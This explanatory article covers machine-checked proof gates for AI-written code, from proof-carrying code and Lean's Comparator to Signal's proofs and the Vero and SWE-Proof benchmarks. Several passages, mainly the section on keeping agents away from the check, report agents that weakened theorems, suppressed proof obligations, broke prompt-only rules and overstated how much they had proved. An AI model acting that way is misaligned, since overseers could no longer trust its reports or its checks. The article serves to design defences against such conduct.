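# Machine-checked verification of AI-generated code and content changes before deployment, and its limits

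## What does it mean to prove a change correct before it goes live?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as a precise description requires. Researchers began building tools for it in the 1960s and have mostly applied it to small, critical pieces of software, such as the core of an operating system, a compiler or a cryptographic library. A team can also require such a proof before release. An automatic step called the deployment gate then lets a proposed change reach the running system only if a machine has checked a proof that the change obeys rules the team wrote beforehand. The change may come from a person or from an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to edit code and run tools largely on its own.

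### Testing and proving

Developers usually rely on tests to decide whether software is ready to release. A test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If a program passes a thousand tests, developers have evidence about those thousand inputs and can only assume that it handles the others correctly too. A proof that the program meets its specification covers every input the specification allows, including those nobody thought of.

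The difference between testing and proof matters most when there are many possible inputs and failures are rare. In May 2026 Apple published proofs for two algorithms in corecrypto, the cryptographic library on its devices, that are meant to withstand future quantum computers. One of the simplest routines in that code adds two lists of 256 numbers, each 16 bits long. The pair of lists has 2^8192 possible values, so tests can try only a tiny fraction of them. A proof can cover all of them by using symbols in place of specific values, just as one can show that (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1 without trying every x. Apple's engineers found a step missing from an early version of the signature algorithm, ML-DSA. In rare cases, the omission would let a value leave its expected range and make the output wrong. According to Apple, the error could have corrupted computations without the existing tests detecting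 it.

Apple kept its tests alongside the proofs. One of its verification tools could not cover every message length, and the proofs about its C code assume that the compiler translates that code correctly. Tests run the compiled code, so they can catch compiler errors that those proofs would miss.

### The basic terms

Suppose a railway sells seats through a small program, and an agent proposes a new version. A *specification* is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program or change must do or must never do. In this case, the specification might be that the program never sells more seats than the train has.

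A verification tool combines the code with the specification and produces *proof obligations*, logical statements that must all be proved before the code counts as meeting the specification. For a program that checks for a free seat before each sale, one obligation is that if sold < capacity, then sold + 1 ≤ capacity.

An *SMT solver* (satisfiability modulo theories) is software that decides whether certain kinds of logical formula have a solution, and it can often settle such a statement without help. The tool gives the solver the negation of the obligation. If no values make the negation true, the obligation holds. If the agent had written the check as sold ≤ capacity, the solver would find a counterexample, such as a train with 100 seats and 100 already sold, where the program would sell one more.

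Harder obligations need a written proof and a *proof checker*, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of the logic. For example, it would reject a proof about the seat counter that covered every later sale but left out the empty train at the start. The small core of the program that checks the steps is called the *kernel*. Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Lean are well-known proof checkers. Their proofs can be too long for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with an AI model in November 2026, that runs to roughly 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean ran the checker on it and declared full confidence in the proof. Programmers have also written several versions of Lean's kernel in different languages, so that a bug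 in one is likely to show up as a disagreement with another.

An *invariant* is a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. "Sold ≤ capacity" is one, because the count starts at zero and a sale is allowed only when a seat is left. Those two facts prove that the condition holds for runs of any length, which is why so much verification consists of looking for a suitable invariant.

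*Model checking* instead explores every reachable state of a finite model to check whether any breaks a rule. If the railway has two sales desks that each read the counter and later write it back, a model checker will find the order of events in which both read 99 and both sell the last seat.

Rules about behaviour over time come in two kinds. A *safety property* is a rule that something bad never happens, such as "no seat goes to two passengers", and a finite record of events is enough to show a breach. A *liveness property* is a rule that something required eventually happens, such as "every buyer eventually gets a ticket or a refusal". No finite record can show a breach of this kind of rule, because the answer may still come later. Both kinds are needed because a program that sells no seats satisfies every safety property about overselling.

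The *trusted base* is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be right for the proof to mean what people think it means. For the railway, it includes the specification, the proof checker, the compiler, the database and the processor.

"Verified" code can also differ in how much has been proved about it. *Absence of run-time errors* means the code never overflows, reads out of bounds or uses uninitialised data. A ticket program that wrongly charges every passenger nothing may still meet this standard. *Functional correctness* means the code computes what its specification says for every permitted input.

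Press reports tend not to distinguish between the two. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), Anthropic announced in autumn 2026 that its model Claude had proved that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries do not crash under stated conditions. That result is useful, but it covers only crashes, so an image decoder that passes could still show the wrong picture. Apple's proofs go further because they show that the code meets the published standards for the two algorithms. But even a proof of functional correctness covers only what the specification states. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of security software that AI agents wrote and proved, describes a key-derivation routine that contained a transposition but passed every proof obligation because nobody had specified the relevant property.

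### Rice's theorem, and why it does not stand in the way

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved a well-known limit on this kind of checking. No program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about their behaviour, such as whether they ever oversell a train. A question is non-trivial as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

Suppose a program D could determine, for every program, whether it ever oversells the train. Take any program P, and build a new program Q that runs P in isolation, throws away its output, and then oversells the train. Q oversells exactly when P finishes. Running D on Q would therefore show whether P ever finishes, but Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can determine this for every P. Hence D cannot exist, and any real analysis tool must reject some good programs, accept some bad ones, or sometimes fail to answer.

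A gate that requires proofs avoids the obstacle because it does not have to answer the question for all programs. The producer submits each change with a proof about that change alone. The proof is a finite text, and the checker only has to compare each step with the rules of the logic. Finding the proof may take ingenuity, luck or a lot of computing, but the producer does that work.

The producer can also choose which program to write. Rice's theorem concerns every possible program, including perverse ones like Q, but the producer needs only one that does the job and has a proof that can be found. If the first version is too clever to prove correct, a simpler one may be provable.

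Requiring a proof still blocks some correct changes, because nobody can find a proof for them. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that some true statements have no proof within a given formal system. A rejection therefore means only that the checker received no valid proof, not that the change is wrong.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee worked out this division of labour at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Their 1996 paper, *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, deals with small programs that applications install inside the operating system so that they can run faster. One example is a packet filter, which picks out the network traffic an application wants. A faulty or hostile filter there could damage the whole machine. The operating system could interpret the filter slowly and check each step, or it could accept only code with a trusted author's cryptographic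 signature. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, the fuller account from 1997, Necula objected that a signature shows only who wrote the code, and that trusted people also make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously.

In his scheme, the receiver, or code consumer, first publishes a safety policy. The policy lists the operations that foreign code may perform, the conditions under which it may perform them, and what each side may assume when one calls the other. The code producer writes a program and derives from the program and the policy a logical formula, called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof with the machine code. The receiver derives the formula again from the code it received, checks that the proof proves that formula, and can then run the code any number of times without further checks.

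Necula and Lee give a small worked case. An operating system keeps a table in which each entry has two words, a tag and a piece of data. A user's code may read both words of its own entry, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. Write *a* for the address of the tag, so that the data sits at *a* + 8. Besides requiring *a* to be a valid 64-bit value, the receiver promises:

readable(*a*), readable(*a* + 8), and if tag ≠ 0 then writable(*a* + 8)

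The user's program has seven instructions and adds one to the data if the tag allows it. The tool works backwards from the last instruction. Each load adds the requirement that its address is readable, each store adds the requirement that its address is writable, and each branch splits the formula into two cases. What comes out, for every *a* and every state of memory, is that the receiver's promise implies:

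readable(*a* + 8), readable(*a* + 8 − 8), and if tag ≠ 0 then writable(*a* + 8)

The odd middle term is there because the program reaches the tag by adding 8 to *a* and then subtracting 8. A human reader can see that *a* + 8 − 8 equals *a*, but the checker accepts this only because the proof uses a rule of 64-bit arithmetic and the promise that *a* is a valid 64-bit value. Checking the whole proof took 1.4 milliseconds on a workstation of the time.

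An attacker can't get code that violates the policy past the check by tampering with the code or its proof. Changing the code almost always changes the formula, so the old proof no longer fits. Changing the proof makes it invalid or makes it prove a different formula. If someone changes both and the check still succeeds, the new code also obeys the policy, which is all the receiver requires. The receiver therefore doesn't need to know or trust the producer, but it must trust its own policy, the tool that derives the formula, and the checker, which was about five pages of C in Necula and Lee's version.

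For four packet filters of 8 to 47 instructions, validation by the receiver took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds, while the producer's prover needed about 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof. The prover sometimes got stuck until a programmer added another fact about arithmetic. The filters contained no loops. A loop requires an invariant, and Necula called finding one in the general case a very difficult problem. He doubted that direct verification of this sort would scale to programs of realistic size and had more hope for compilers that would produce a proof as they translated.

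### Why the idea has returned

For a long time, software was rarely proved correct because, for most programs, a proof cost more than the bugs it would have prevented. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core verified in 2009. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line of code.

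Demand for verification has grown with the volume of code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They found that recorded code changes rose by 40% with autocomplete tools, and by a cumulative 180% once developers also had autonomous agents. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the study. The economists attribute this gap to human bottlenecks between writing and shipping. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which is low enough that more AI does little to make up for scarce human work.

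Review is one of those human steps, and a plausible culprit, though the estimate does not single it out. More direct testimony comes from interviews cited in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026): one practitioner's weekly output had gone from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000, and another described a backlog of changes because generation had outpaced review. These are two people's reports. Still, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, have figures for a whole company. They studied 802 developers at a firm that had told its engineers to double their merged changes, and by April 2026 output per head stood at 2.09 times the earlier level. (A target of that kind may also tempt people to split their work into smaller pieces.)

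A proof lets reviewers read a short specification instead of all the code. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) starts from the premise that review is a bottleneck and contrasts 5,000 lines of generated code with a 25-line specification. People would study the specification, and the kernel would check the proof that the code meets it. Demand for verification is also growing because AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws very quickly. Metz, reporting for the New York Times in autumn 2026, describes several start-ups that are building AI verifiers in response.

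None of this would help if proofs still took as much work as they did for seL4, but AI agents have reduced that work faster than most specialists expected. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) is a verification researcher's account of asking a coding agent to prove one stage of a compiler correct. The agent produced about 7,800 lines of proof in roughly four days, while a comparable proof had taken the researcher several months by hand. The researcher wrote none of the agent's proof but had to explain the underlying reasoning when the agent got stuck. By July 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reported an agent that proved every lemma in its target set, each in a single session without human involvement. In November, a Google DeepMind team announced a proof, written largely by agents, of the encryption code in the messaging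 app Signal.

Kleppmann expects this to work for the same reason Necula relied on. A language model may invent nonsense, but the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. However, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove, and a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Weakening the theorem doesn't work in Necula's scheme, because the receiver itself derives the formula to be proved from its own policy and the code it received.

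## How would a deployment gate that demands a proof work?

In proof-carrying code, the receiver fixes a policy in advance. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for the actions of AI agents, with a short cryptographic certificate as the proof. A gate for software changes is harder to set up because it often has to enforce rules about what a program should compute. No tool can derive these rules from a general policy such as "read only your own memory", so a person has to write or approve them. The gate must verify that the agent proved the program follows those exact rules, and that users receive the same program.

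Suppose a company's payment software must divide A cents among n payees, and the company asks an AI agent to write the function. This function is small enough to follow through every step.

### Approving and freezing the specification

The person in charge of payments wants no cent to go missing or appear from nowhere, and wants the shares to be as equal as whole cents allow. For whole numbers A ≥ 0 and n ≥ 1, and with whole numbers s₁ to sₙ as the shares, the specification is:

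s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = A

sᵢ − sⱼ ≤ 1 for every pair of payees i and j

The program may still choose who gets an extra cent when the amount does not divide evenly. If the person accepts that, they approve the specification and store it where the agent can read but not change it.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a working version of this step in a system where AI agents write programs that check the answers of SMT solvers and similar tools. A person reviews each specification for intent, while reviewing agents search for counterexamples, which become tests. After that, the system blocks the implementing agents from editing the specification, which also preserves any mistakes the person approved. An agent that finds the specification unworkable can report a conflict with evidence.

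In a large program, a person needs to freeze only the contracts of the functions that outside programs call. A contract consists of a precondition, which the caller must meet, and a postcondition, which the function then guarantees. The splitting function has the preconditions A ≥ 0 and n ≥ 1, and its postcondition is the two conditions on the shares. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) froze contracts in this way in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, and had an agent prove Rust code correct with Verus, a verification tool that passes its proof obligations to an SMT solver.

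The agent could write its own contracts for internal helper functions. This is safe because if a helper's contract is too weak, the proof of the outer function fails. Sun and colleagues also froze the verifier's configuration and the library of facts that proofs may assume, because both affect what the verifier checks and what it assumes.

### From a counterexample to a proof

The agent's first version gives each payee A/n cents, rounded down. A developer tests it with A = 100 and n = 4. Each payee gets 25 cents, the shares sum to 100, and the test passes.

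The verification tool derives two obligations from the code and the specification. The one about equal shares is trivial, since everyone gets the same amount. The one about the total is:

n × ⌊A/n⌋ = A for every A ≥ 0 and n ≥ 1

The solver returns a counterexample, such as A = 100 and n = 3. Each payee then gets 33 cents, so the shares sum to 99 and one cent is missing. A real solver might return a smaller case, such as one cent for two payees, where both get nothing. *The Prover Is the Judge* uses the same kind of feedback. When the tool can't prove an obligation, the agent gets a precise error message, often with a counterexample, and tries again.

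The repaired function gives the first r payees q + 1 cents each and the other n − r payees q cents each, where q is ⌊A/n⌋ and r is the remainder, A mod n. With A = 100 and n = 3, q is 33 and r is 1, so the shares are 34, 33 and 33.

The proof is short. By the definition of division with remainder, A = nq + r, with r at least 0 and less than n. Adding up the shares gives:

r(q + 1) + (n − r)q = rq + r + nq − rq = nq + r = A

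Every share is either q or q + 1, so no two differ by more than 1.

If the program hands out the money in a loop, the tool also needs an invariant, such as that after the first i payees, the program has paid out iq + min(i, r) cents. At the start, the amount paid and the formula are both zero. While i is less than r, the next payee gets q + 1 cents, and the formula also grows by q + 1. After that, each payee gets q cents, and the formula grows by q because min(i, r) stays at r. When i reaches n, the program has paid out nq + r cents, which is A.

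A solver can often check such steps if it is given the invariant, but it may get stuck on formulas that multiply two unknown whole numbers, like n and q here, because no program can decide all formulas of that kind. The agent therefore submits the invariant and any intermediate facts along with the code.

### Rebuilding and checking

The agent has presumably run the verifier already and seen it succeed. The gate ignores that result, because a leftover file or a changed setting on the agent's machine could have produced it. In Philipp's system, a separate agent repeats every check from a clean state. It rebuilds the software and compares the binaries bit for bit with the original agent's.

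Building a proof carries some risk because Lean proofs can contain small programs that construct the proof, and these can perform any action on the machine that runs them. Lean's developers therefore distinguish honest proof attempts from possibly malicious ones, and they treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. For high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes, they recommend building the proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can access. A gate that releases software without human review should probably count as high-risk too.

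Lean's *Comparator* compares a challenge file, written in a trusted environment, with a solution file from the party that claims to have a proof. The challenge states the theorem and leaves a gap where the proof should go. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results to a format that it can inspect without running the submitted code again. It then checks that the theorem and every definition it uses are the same in both files. The definitions matter because two theorems can have identical wording but different meanings, for example if the files define "sum" differently.

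Next, Comparator checks the axioms, which are the statements a proof uses without proving them. Most Lean proofs need at most three standard ones: that statements which imply each other are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and that equivalent objects become equal once they are grouped into classes. An unfinished proof shows up as an additional axiom, even if the gap is in a lemma that the proof uses only indirectly. So does any assumption the submitter has added. For instance, a submitter could prove the rounding-down version correct by adding the false axiom that n always divides A. The proof would be valid, but the gate would reject it because of the extra axiom.

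Finally, Comparator runs the proof through Lean's kernel again and, if the user wants, through a second, independently written kernel. The outcome still depends on the challenge file. One participant on the Lean community's forum called it a trap to generate that file automatically from an untrusted source such as an AI. One Lean benchmark accordingly gives solvers a folder for their own work, with instructions not to change the statement, the configuration or the connecting file.

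Verus specifications sit next to the code, so there is no separate theorem to compare. Sun and colleagues take a snapshot of the specification at the start of each task and require the specification to match it at the end.

### Tying the proof to the release

An accepted proof applies only to the exact text that was checked. If the release script picks up an old build of the splitting function, users get the version that loses cents, even though the records show a valid proof.

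Comparing *hashes* prevents this kind of mix-up. A hash is a short value computed from the bytes of a file, and in practice two different files never have the same one. The gate records the hashes of the specification, source code, proof and compiled program, along with the tool versions, and signs the record. Before installing a file, the deployment system computes its hash and refuses to continue if it differs from the recorded one. The proof is usually about the source code, but users run the compiled program, so the gate must either compile the program itself or confirm that the approved source compiles to exactly the same bytes.

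*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the same principle to the calls AI agents make to tools. A verdict applies only to the exact request the checker examined, with the same tool and input. When the input contains executable code, the compiler must also ensure that the code behaves at run time as the definitions in the proof specify.

Not all existing systems complete this step. Philipp's system gives each piece of software a manifest that lists what a user must still trust and why. A tool fails the software if its unproved assumptions don't match the list. But nobody outside the agents' environment yet signs the manifests or ties them to a hash of the binary, so a user who receives a program and a manifest can't confirm from the manifest alone that the two belong together.

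### When there is no proof

The gate rejects a change if the proof is missing or incomplete, or if the checker runs out of time. The agent should usually then get another try, up to some limit. In Sun and colleagues' system, the agent ends each round with one of four reports: it has finished, it has used up its budget, the task needs splitting into smaller parts, or a contract is false. The controlling program treats all four as advice. It accepts "finished" only if its own checks pass, and "false contract" only with a machine-verified counterexample.

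A person has to step in when the specification itself is wrong. Suppose the payments manager had forgotten to require n ≥ 1. With A = 100 and n = 0, there are no shares, and an empty list can't sum to 100, so no program could meet the specification. The agent can report this counterexample, and the manager can add the missing condition and approve the revised specification.

In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case from published mathematics. The printed theorem allowed a parameter k to be zero in a boundary case where its conclusion fails, so the formal version requires k > 0. Their agents filed 25 notes about possible disagreements with the published paper, and people decided each time whether to correct the paper's statement or repair the formal version. For ordinary build failures, the system stops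 after five automatic repairs in a row and hands the problem to a maintainer. Limits like these also protect reviewers, because a gate that refers every difficult change to a person soon brings back the review backlog it was meant to reduce.

### Re-proving after a partial change

Contracts let a company edit the splitting function without having to prove all its payment software again. Suppose a payroll module calls the function and needs the shares to sum to A. The proof for payroll uses only the function's contract, not its code. If the agent later changes the function to give the extra cents to the last payees instead of the first, only the function needs a new proof.

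A change to the contract can affect other modules. If a new version guarantees only that the shares sum to at most A, every module that relied on the exact total needs checking again. Proofs also need rechecking when a shared definition or a library they use changes. A new version of the verifier can affect every proof in the system.

Agents can easily miss these effects. In an early run by Sun and colleagues, the agent proved its target in five cases but broke proofs in neighbouring modules, and the verifier's output for the target did not show the broken proofs. The system now re-verifies the area around the target and every file the agent edited. At the end of the main experiment, the researchers checked the whole library in a fresh environment with a fixed version of Verus, which completed 2,031 checks without an error.

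Lean offers a similar choice. Its lean4checker tool can re-check selected modules and assume the others are correct, which saves time but makes the result depend on the earlier checks. A gate can use partial checks while an agent works and still check everything before release. The full check is practical for moderately sized software. Philipp reports that Verus took about 23 minutes on a laptop to verify 20 Rust packages, and that independently checking the solver's answers took about as long.

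### Signal's proofs on every code change

The messaging service Signal has used such a gate for part of its code since 2025. Its new protocol component, SPQR, regularly replaces a conversation's encryption keys in a way that should withstand quantum computers. Connell and Schmidt (2025), two of its developers, explain in *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets* how they keep the proofs up to date.

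Whenever a Signal developer uploads a change, a server builds the program and runs the tests, a common practice called continuous integration. For SPQR, the server also translates the Rust code into F\*, a language for writing and checking proofs, and runs the proofs again. The proofs show that core parts of the code are correct, that functions respect their preconditions and postconditions, and that the component never panics, Rust's term for stopping abruptly on an error. The developers add assertions that crash the app if something that should be impossible happens, and the proofs show that none of these assertions can fail.

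If a proof fails, the build fails, and the developer has to fix the problem. Connell and Schmidt say the fix is usually as simple as adding a precondition or postcondition, or returning an error when a value is out of range. Their experience counts against the common worry that verified code can't keep changing.

Signal's gate also differs from one for untrusted agents because the person who wrote the code can change the specification by adding a precondition. Requiring that n divide A would make the rounding-down version of the splitting function pass in the same way. Every caller would then have to prove that n divides A, which would expose the problem, but only if the callers are part of the verified code. Bhargavan (2025), in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, notes that the proofs cover only the core of the new SPQR code and that verifying the full Signal codebase is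 still some way off. This arrangement is reasonable when developers want the code to be right, but an agent under pressure to pass the gate would need a frozen contract at the boundary.

Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the developers of Lean have since started Signal Shot, a project to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation in Lean.

### Axiom audits in the MIP\*=RE project

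Lu and colleagues applied a stricter gate to the proof of MIP\*=RE, a theorem about what a referee can verify by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement. They formalised one of the proof's main components in 63 days, and agents wrote all 126,367 lines of the Lean code.

Agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code. For each pull request that changed the Lean files or the build settings, a server compiled the library and listed the axioms behind the monitored theorems, including those inherited from other lemmas. If the main theorem depended on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones, the build failed. The team added this audit in April 2026, after an automated tracker found an unfinished proof among the dependencies of a new result.

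An axiom audit can't catch an assumption that is part of the theorem itself. "If n divides A, then equal shares sum to A" is true and needs no unusual axioms, but it isn't what the payments manager asked for. On 29 April, Lu and colleagues' project had only one explicit gap left, yet 114 of its 283 target statements were not fully formalised, often because a missing step had moved into another theorem's assumptions. The team then added automatic checks for suspicious assumptions and had agents compare the statements with the paper again.

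Comparing the theorem with a separately held statement addresses this problem more directly. In July 2026 the team exported the main theorem and all the definitions it depends on, without the proof, into a single file. Comparator confirmed that the library proves exactly that theorem. Anyone can regenerate the statement and check that it matches the held copy byte for byte.

The order of events differed from the payments example, because the team took the held statement from the agents' library after the proof was complete. The held statement guards against later changes, but it can't show by itself that the agents formalised the right theorem. The project relied on people to check that. A co-author of the original mathematical paper compared the statement with the published one and, together with the team, reviewed the definitions down to Lean's basic concepts.

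### Keeping the agent away from the check

Researchers have repeatedly seen agents suppress proof obligations instead of proving them. Honest mistakes can look much the same, and Philipp could not tell from the data which of the failures in that project were deliberate. A gate doesn't have to distinguish the two, as long as the agent can't influence the specification, the tool settings or the checker.

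Instructions alone do not achieve this. In the early run by Sun and colleagues, the agent reported that it had proved 97.1% of the cryptographic library curve25519-dalek. A manual audit found 11 claimed proofs that did not hold up, besides the five that had broken other modules. The system mechanically enforced the ban on changing the specification, and that rule held for all 451 rounds. The agent broke the two other rules, which existed only in its prompt. The same model, starting afresh, proved corrected versions of all 11 properties for $45, so lack of ability was not the main cause. After the researchers turned the rules into eight automatic checks, their system completed the library's proofs in 11.4 hours, this time writing the internal specifications as well.

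The files that define the checks need protection too. In the MIP\*=RE project, agents could propose changes to the AI reviewers' instructions, but each review loaded its instructions from a protected copy of the code, so no agent could relax the standards for its own submission.

Philipp tested such protections by planting defects and checking which ones they caught. The verified checkers rejected all five false certificates, but the tools around them missed two of three changes to a frozen specification until Philipp repaired the protection. Repeating the same test can't show that the repaired protection would stop a new kind of attack. The tools also run under the same operating-system account as the agents, so an agent could deliberately disable them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* points out that running the checker as a separate process is not enough without access restrictions. The gate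 therefore needs its own account, and preferably its own machine, where the agent can submit files but has no permission to change anything else.

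## How well can AI agents write software together with its proof?

A well-protected gate is useful only if agents can get good changes through it. Benchmarks are the fairest measure of how often they can, because they count failures as well as successes. Individual projects show how far agents can get with expert help and plenty of computing power, but researchers are more likely to publish the successful ones.

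### Vero: whole projects in Lean

Until recently, most benchmarks in this field consisted of single functions, or of finished code that lacked only its proofs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 whole software projects, each with several interdependent modules. The agents worked in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. Thirteen projects come from software that already had formal specifications in another language. The other 30 come from popular Python libraries. AI agents drafted their specifications from the documentation and tests, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. Together, the projects contain 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove.

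One example is a ledger of bank accounts. For every account number *id* and every ledger *L*, one of its specifications says:

if exists(*id*, *L*) = false, then balance(*id*, create(*id*, *L*)) = 0

This specification requires a newly created account to start with a balance of zero. On its own it rules out very little, because a function that created the new account and deleted all the others would satisfy it. The researchers therefore made sure that several specifications constrain each function in the Python-based projects.

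In the main version of the task, the agent has to write the code and prove that it meets every specification. In another version, the agent receives working code and has to write only the proofs. A project counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification, because a bug could go undetected if even one is left unproved, and an average over all specifications would mostly reflect the easy ones.

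Ye and colleagues tested four configurations of frontier models. The best one solved 27 of the 43 projects (63%) when it had to write both code and proofs. Every configuration failed on the same ten projects in both versions of the task, and on the hardest ones even the best agent proved no specifications. The agents failed mostly on projects with invariants that span several modules, rules about protocol consistency, or their own mathematical theories. They tended to work on each specification separately, when they first needed to prove lemmas that many proofs could share.

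Being free to write the code helped agents on some projects, because they could avoid an algorithm that was hard to verify and write a simpler one that met the same specifications. On harder projects, agents often rewrote one part of the code and broke proofs elsewhere. The simpler algorithm may also have drawbacks that the score doesn't reflect. If an agent replaces a fast search with one that checks every entry in turn, the new program still passes unless a specification limits its running time.

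Agents could also prove that a task was impossible. Suppose one specification requires a closed account to have no balance, not even zero, and another requires every account ever opened to have a balance of at least zero. No program can satisfy both once somebody closes an account. In Vero each specification is a statement about an arbitrary implementation, so an agent can prove that no implementation meets all of them, and Lean can check the proof. An agent may also prove that the supplied code violates a specification. While the researchers were building the benchmark, such proofs exposed several errors that they had missed in manual review.

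Ye and colleagues also had to guard against a trick that an axiom audit may not catch. Lean lets a programmer define a function one way for proofs and attach different code for the computer to run. For example, an agent writing a function to split a payment among several payees could prove that a suitable list of shares always exists, then define the function as "whichever list meets the specification". This definition is correct by construction, so the proof is easy, but the agent could then attach code that pays everyone nothing. The grader looks for such constructions using fixed rules and a language model as a judge. The judge can make mistakes, so this part of the grading is less reliable than the kernel's check of the proof.

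### SWE-Proof: real bug reports

Projects in Vero come with an average of 63 precise specifications. Programmers rarely receive that much detail, and more often get a bug report in plain English. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) builds on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent receives the issue description and the project's code, and its fix succeeds if it passes hidden tests. *SWE-PROOF* adds a formal specification, a reference solution and a proof for each issue.

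In one of the issues, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of some histograms because it calculated the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points. The formal specification requires the smallest box that contains all the original points. If there is at least one point, then:

xmin ≤ x ≤ xmax and ymin ≤ y ≤ ymax for every point (x, y)

some point has x = xmin, some point has x = xmax, some point has y = ymin, and some point has y = ymax

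The second condition is easy to forget. Without it, a program could return an enormous box every time and still satisfy the specification.

Proving everything that the fix depends on would mean verifying large parts of Matplotlib. Ma and colleagues verify only the new or changed code and make assumptions about the existing functions it calls. For this fix, they assume that the function supplying the points returns all of them, in order, when simplification is off. They tested each assumption on random inputs and on cases written by an agent, rejecting any that was violated even once. Passing these tests is good evidence for an assumption but doesn't prove it.

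The benchmark supports three verification tools. Nagini verifies Python code with type annotations, and Velvet is a language inside Lean for programs with loops and changing variables. Both send the proof obligations to an SMT solver. With plain Lean, an agent writes the proof. The solvers are faster than this, but if one times out, the agent has no other way to finish the proof.

All three tools check a model of the fix written in their own language, but the project needs a patch to its Python code. The proof covers the patch only if the patch and the model behave alike. For their model solutions, Ma and colleagues compared the two versions on at least 100,000 generated inputs. With Velvet and Lean, this comparison uses an agent's Python translation, which they consider the weakest part of their guarantee. A gate that relied on such a proof to release Python code would have the same gap.

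Ma and colleagues evaluated one model, Claude Opus 4.8. Without a formal specification, it resolved 85.0% of the issues, and about a quarter of the patches that passed all the hidden tests were still wrong for some input. A structured specification in plain English did not fix that. When the agent received a correct formal specification, it resolved 95.1%, which eliminated about two thirds of the failures.

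When the agent had to write the specification itself, the gain disappeared too. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed the researchers' audit. Usually the agent had specified part of the required behaviour and left the rest open, much like a bounding box without the second condition. Bad specifications also went along with bad fixes: 92% of those from unresolved issues failed the audit, against 51% of those from resolved ones. (These two percentages must come from a different count than the 56%, because if more than half fail in both groups, more than half can't pass overall.)

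The 95.1% probably overstates the method's performance somewhat, because Ma and colleagues' specification writer could see the correct patch and the hidden tests, which a team that has just received a bug report wouldn't have. Ma and colleagues screened the specifications for anything that gave away the fix, but a specification written with this access still describes very precisely what the tests require. Some of the improvement may come from that information and not from the proof.

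### Verifying libraries that people already use

Verification of working software has gone furthest in cryptographic code. In June 2025 Microsoft announced that it would formally verify new Rust algorithms in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library behind Windows and Azure. Microsoft uses Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust into Lean. Rust's ownership rules prevent one part of a program from changing data while another part is using it. Aeneas relies on this to turn a function that changes a list in place into one that takes the old list and returns a new one. Whoever writes the proof can then treat the program as a set of ordinary mathematical functions and ignore where data is stored in memory. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) reports on a similar method in which AI systems write the proofs.

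Other projects verify the compiled program, so they don't have to trust the compiler or a translator. OSS-Verify, by Anthropic and the company Theorem, appears to be the project behind the proofs that 239 entry points in open-source libraries don't crash. *Pre-QED* (2026) explains that OSS-Verify combines a library with its fuzz harness, a small program that developers have already written to feed the library many random inputs. OSS-Verify compiles both into one program for RISC-V processors, and agents prove that program correct. If an agent finds a real bug, it repairs the library, and the system generates a new specification for the repaired program.

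Reusing the harness let the project cover so many libraries because nobody had to annotate them. But a harness uses the library in only one way. It may, for example, open an image, decode it and close it, while a real application decodes the same image twice. *Pre-QED* shows that a proof about the harness can hold while the library still contains bugs. It proposes that agents verify the entire library, and it publishes a set of harnesses as open challenges.

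### AlphaProof Code and the Signal library

The most ambitious result so far is the verification of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. On 10 November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026) that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code system had verified libsignal's core protections down to the machine instructions. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) quotes their claim that nobody had formally verified the implementation of such a widely deployed protocol before, with or without AI.

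The proofs cover two parts of the protocol, PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet. PQXDH lets two people establish a shared secret even if one of them is offline, using information that person has left on a server. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the encryption keys during the conversation. This is meant to stop someone who steals the current keys from reading earlier messages, and to make the conversation secure again after the intruder loses access. The agents proved confidentiality and authentication properties, including protection before and after certain compromises.

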